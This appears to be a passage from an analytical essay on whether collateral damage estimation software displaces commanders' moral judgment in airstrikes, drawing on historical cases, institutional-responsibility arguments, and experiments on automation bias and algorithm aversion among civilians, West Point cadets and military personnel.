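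Emery reports the story secondhand, and it does not fit well with other accounts. Any strike estimated to kill more than thirty civilians reportedly needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval, so Franks could not have made the final decision. US forces also hit only twenty of the targets on Central Command's list of high estimates.

Even if the quotation is exact, it is odd evidence that computation replaced judgment. The estimates gave Franks a reason to stop or change 22 attacks, and he went ahead with all of them. The quotation does not include his reasons. He may have thought the targets were worth the deaths, in which case he treated the estimates as one input and gave them little weight. He may have decided beforehand. Or he may have felt, as Emery believes, that asking for the numbers fulfilled his duty to civilians.

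#### What came before the software

There is only weak evidence that commanders deliberated more before they had the software, as they must have if calculation displaced deliberation. Christensen describes a study, finished in 1956 by the Strategic Air Command, the nuclear arm of the Air Force, in which "Population" appears as a target category more than 1,600 times. Emery notes that in February 1991 two 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs killed roughly 400 civilians in Iraq's Amiriyah shelter, which the military had mistaken for a command center. At that time engineers estimated damage separately for each target, which took a very long time.

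The Kosovo campaign, with its nightly online meetings about targets, is a better example of an earlier period of deliberation. But the staff already had a four-tier procedure for estimating collateral damage, and the estimate took up most of the discussion. Calculation and deliberation went on together, though the calculation may have crowded out other subjects.

Emery also argues that working with numbers numbs people, and gives an example from the research organization RAND. In the early 1950s, four analysts there laid circles representing hydrogen-bomb damage over maps and worked out that 55 bombs could kill 35 million people in the Soviet Union. One of them, Jim Lipp, calculated that using the bombs on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even under the best circumstances. The result almost made him vomit, and he left the project. Later analysts discussed tens of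 millions of deaths quite casually.

The story only partly supports Emery, since the calculation made the deaths real to Lipp. People became numb later, after they had grown used to such figures. If the same is true of airstrikes, a commander may think hard about the first estimate of ten casualties and much less about the hundredth.

### Alternatives that commanders might have missed

Defenders of the software can answer that it gave commanders more to deliberate about. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and they can't choose a precaution that hasn't occurred to them. Planners who quickly tested many versions of an attack with Bugsplat might find one, such as a different heading, that a commander working from instinct would have missed. Heather Wilson made a general claim of this kind as secretary of the Air Force, which had bought a great deal of computing. Emery quotes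 her as saying that it "has allowed us to make better decisions as combatants".

The 2017 strike in west Mosul also supports the defenders' case, since planners had made no estimate for the building. A proper estimate would at least have required someone to consider how many people might be inside.

Chapa goes further and argues that militaries that give commanders unpredictable AI tools have a duty to reduce the uncertainty, because commanders have to judge proportionality from what they can foresee. Militaries can do this by improving the algorithms and by training commanders to recognize when a system is likely to fail. On this view, commanders should rely on a tool about as much as its reliability warrants, and the military has to tell them how much that is.

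However, the software's options are all versions of the same attack. A planner can try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuze or a night strike, but the program has no option for waiting a week, sending troops to capture the target or leaving it alone. A staff that has spent two hours getting an estimate down from 20 to 6 may also feel that it has earned the strike. So the tools can improve the discussion of how to attack while shortening the discussion of whether to attack at all. This seems more worrying than the claim that software replaced ethics, and it would be easier to check, because researchers could look at how often staffs called off a strike after running an estimate.

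### Crawford and the responsibility of institutions

Emery's argument is mostly about what goes on in a commander's head. In a 2013 book, the political scientist Neta Crawford asked instead about the organization around the commander. As Devitt (2022) summarizes her, Crawford divides collateral damage into three kinds:

- genuine accidents;
- systemic harm, which comes from an organization's rules, procedures and training, and from the stresses of war;
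- harm that commanders can foresee and do not intend, but accept as a military necessity.

Crawford argues that militaries tend to treat systemic harm as accidental. When a strike goes wrong, they look for individuals who misbehaved or broke down, and leave the procedures unchanged. They also have wide legal latitude to call foreseeable deaths necessary. She thinks changing the procedures could save many lives.

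A collateral damage estimate is an example of such a procedure. Suppose the standard population table treats schools as empty at night, but displaced families are sleeping in schools across a city. The analyst uses the table correctly, the commander reasonably trusts the analyst, and the strike kills a family. This may be an accident the first time, but if it keeps happening and nobody changes the table, the harm is systemic. Punishing the commander would do little to prevent more deaths, because the people who could prevent them are those who maintain the table.

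Some philosophers object that an organization can't be morally responsible because it can't feel guilt or shame. Devitt replies that people do blame corporations for harmful decisions, and she holds both individuals and military organizations responsible. A more practical worry is that commanders will blame the institution by saying they followed the procedure. Crawford thinks institutions both enable and limit individuals' moral choices, so a commander who saw the laundry on the roof would still have to answer for ignoring it.

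Devitt worries more about commanders who take too much of the blame. She writes that people are blameworthy only if they know the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Information systems can weaken all three conditions by nudging a person toward the algorithm's assessment. She calls people affected this way "cooked apples", meaning good people whom the military has put in an impossible position. Dunlap's second remark describes one way this can happen. A commander who sees only the final number knows little about the situation, and one who must explain every departure from it is not entirely free to decide.

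Institutions also determine whether commanders have any skill at judging civilian harm that they could lose by relying on software. Marguiles reports that, according to RAND, training in avoiding such harm was "negligible" in many US commands, and the military lacked the means to monitor trends in it. If commanders rarely learned to judge the harm without a tool, the software can't have taken that ability away. The Joint Targeting School has protected analysts' skill to some extent by making students work from tables. There seems to be no public test of whether commanders judge strikes less well without an estimate.

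### Experiments on trust in automated advice

In psychology, *automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Trusting automated output and rejecting it have both contributed to deaths in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, faulty automatic identification by the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The system's crews were in the practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

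#### Nine thousand members of the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied these tendencies with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the wing and tail shapes in pictures of aircraft to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with time limits of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

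Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Having some knowledge of AI, but not a lot, seems to have made people more willing to defer to it. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

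Participants were sometimes right to change their answers, because the advice was often correct. They also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to follow an aid that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

Trained analysts have more skill than the experiment's participants, and usually more than the ten seconds participants had. Participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a commander usually has no casualty figure in mind before the staff present one. The experiment may therefore understate how much people rely on an estimate. Commands could have commanders write down roughly how much harm they expect before they see the estimate. A large gap between the two figures would give them a reason to ask questions.

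#### West Point cadets

In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers' model estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group.

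The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft, with 77 percent of their practice answers correct against 52 percent for the public. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They could not show that military training caused the gap, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

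Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, or about 1,040. Half of those, about 520, would have been easier rounds. That nearly matches the 516 trials in the comparison, so the comparison seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right and kept their answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

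In the finding most relevant to collateral damage, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the aid had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the aid was an AI or a person. Relying more on a tested aid is sensible if the description of the testing is accurate. Officers who use DCiDE hear that it is the approved tool and draws on accredited data, but the testing behind that approval covers mostly weapon effects and much less how many people are in a building. A sensible officer could therefore have good reason to trust the blast calculation but mistakenly trust the headcount as much.

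The cadets could not make errors of omission, because they always answered before they saw any advice. Such errors may matter most in a collateral damage estimate, because the commander sees no warning about a family in the shop next door if nobody has recorded them.

Experience with a good tool can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Most strikes with low estimates probably seem to go well, partly because aerial video misses deaths indoors. Commanders would then rarely see the tool proved wrong, and would come to trust it more than they should.

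Speed may add to the problem. According to the same researchers, about twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting system to match the performance of the 2003 invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Fewer people now look at each target, and they have less time to notice what is missing. Kahn and colleagues add that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not the operator's psychology, and Crawford would call the resulting deaths systemic.

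#### Serving personnel

Studies of serving officers are valuable because cadets do not approve airstrikes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes a survey in which each officer rated nine randomly generated scenarios. Nearly one hundred responses produced more than 800 ratings. According to Kahn and colleagues, research of this kind shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

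These officers are closer to the people who make targeting decisions, but they were a convenience sample and reported only their attitudes. An officer who favors careful oversight in a classroom may act differently late at night when a target is about to drive away.

A much larger study came closer to real targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for targeting decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they showed strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was especially pronounced when the collateral damage would be high. Explanations of the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

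The experiments are good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, but they don't show how far soldiers rely on a damage estimate, because they tested trust in the AI's recommendations. An officer could be wary of an AI that picks targets and still accept the software's casualty predictions uncritically. A participant who turns down a strike because the expected damage is high, for example, may be trusting the damage figure completely.

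A direct test would have to vary the estimate itself. Researchers could give serving commanders realistic strike proposals, some with an estimate that leaves out a building visibly in use, and count how many commanders notice. They could ask half of the commanders for their own estimate first, and vary how long everyone has to decide. This would measure errors of omission and show whether officers who are good at rejecting bad advice are also good at noticing when an estimate leaves people out.
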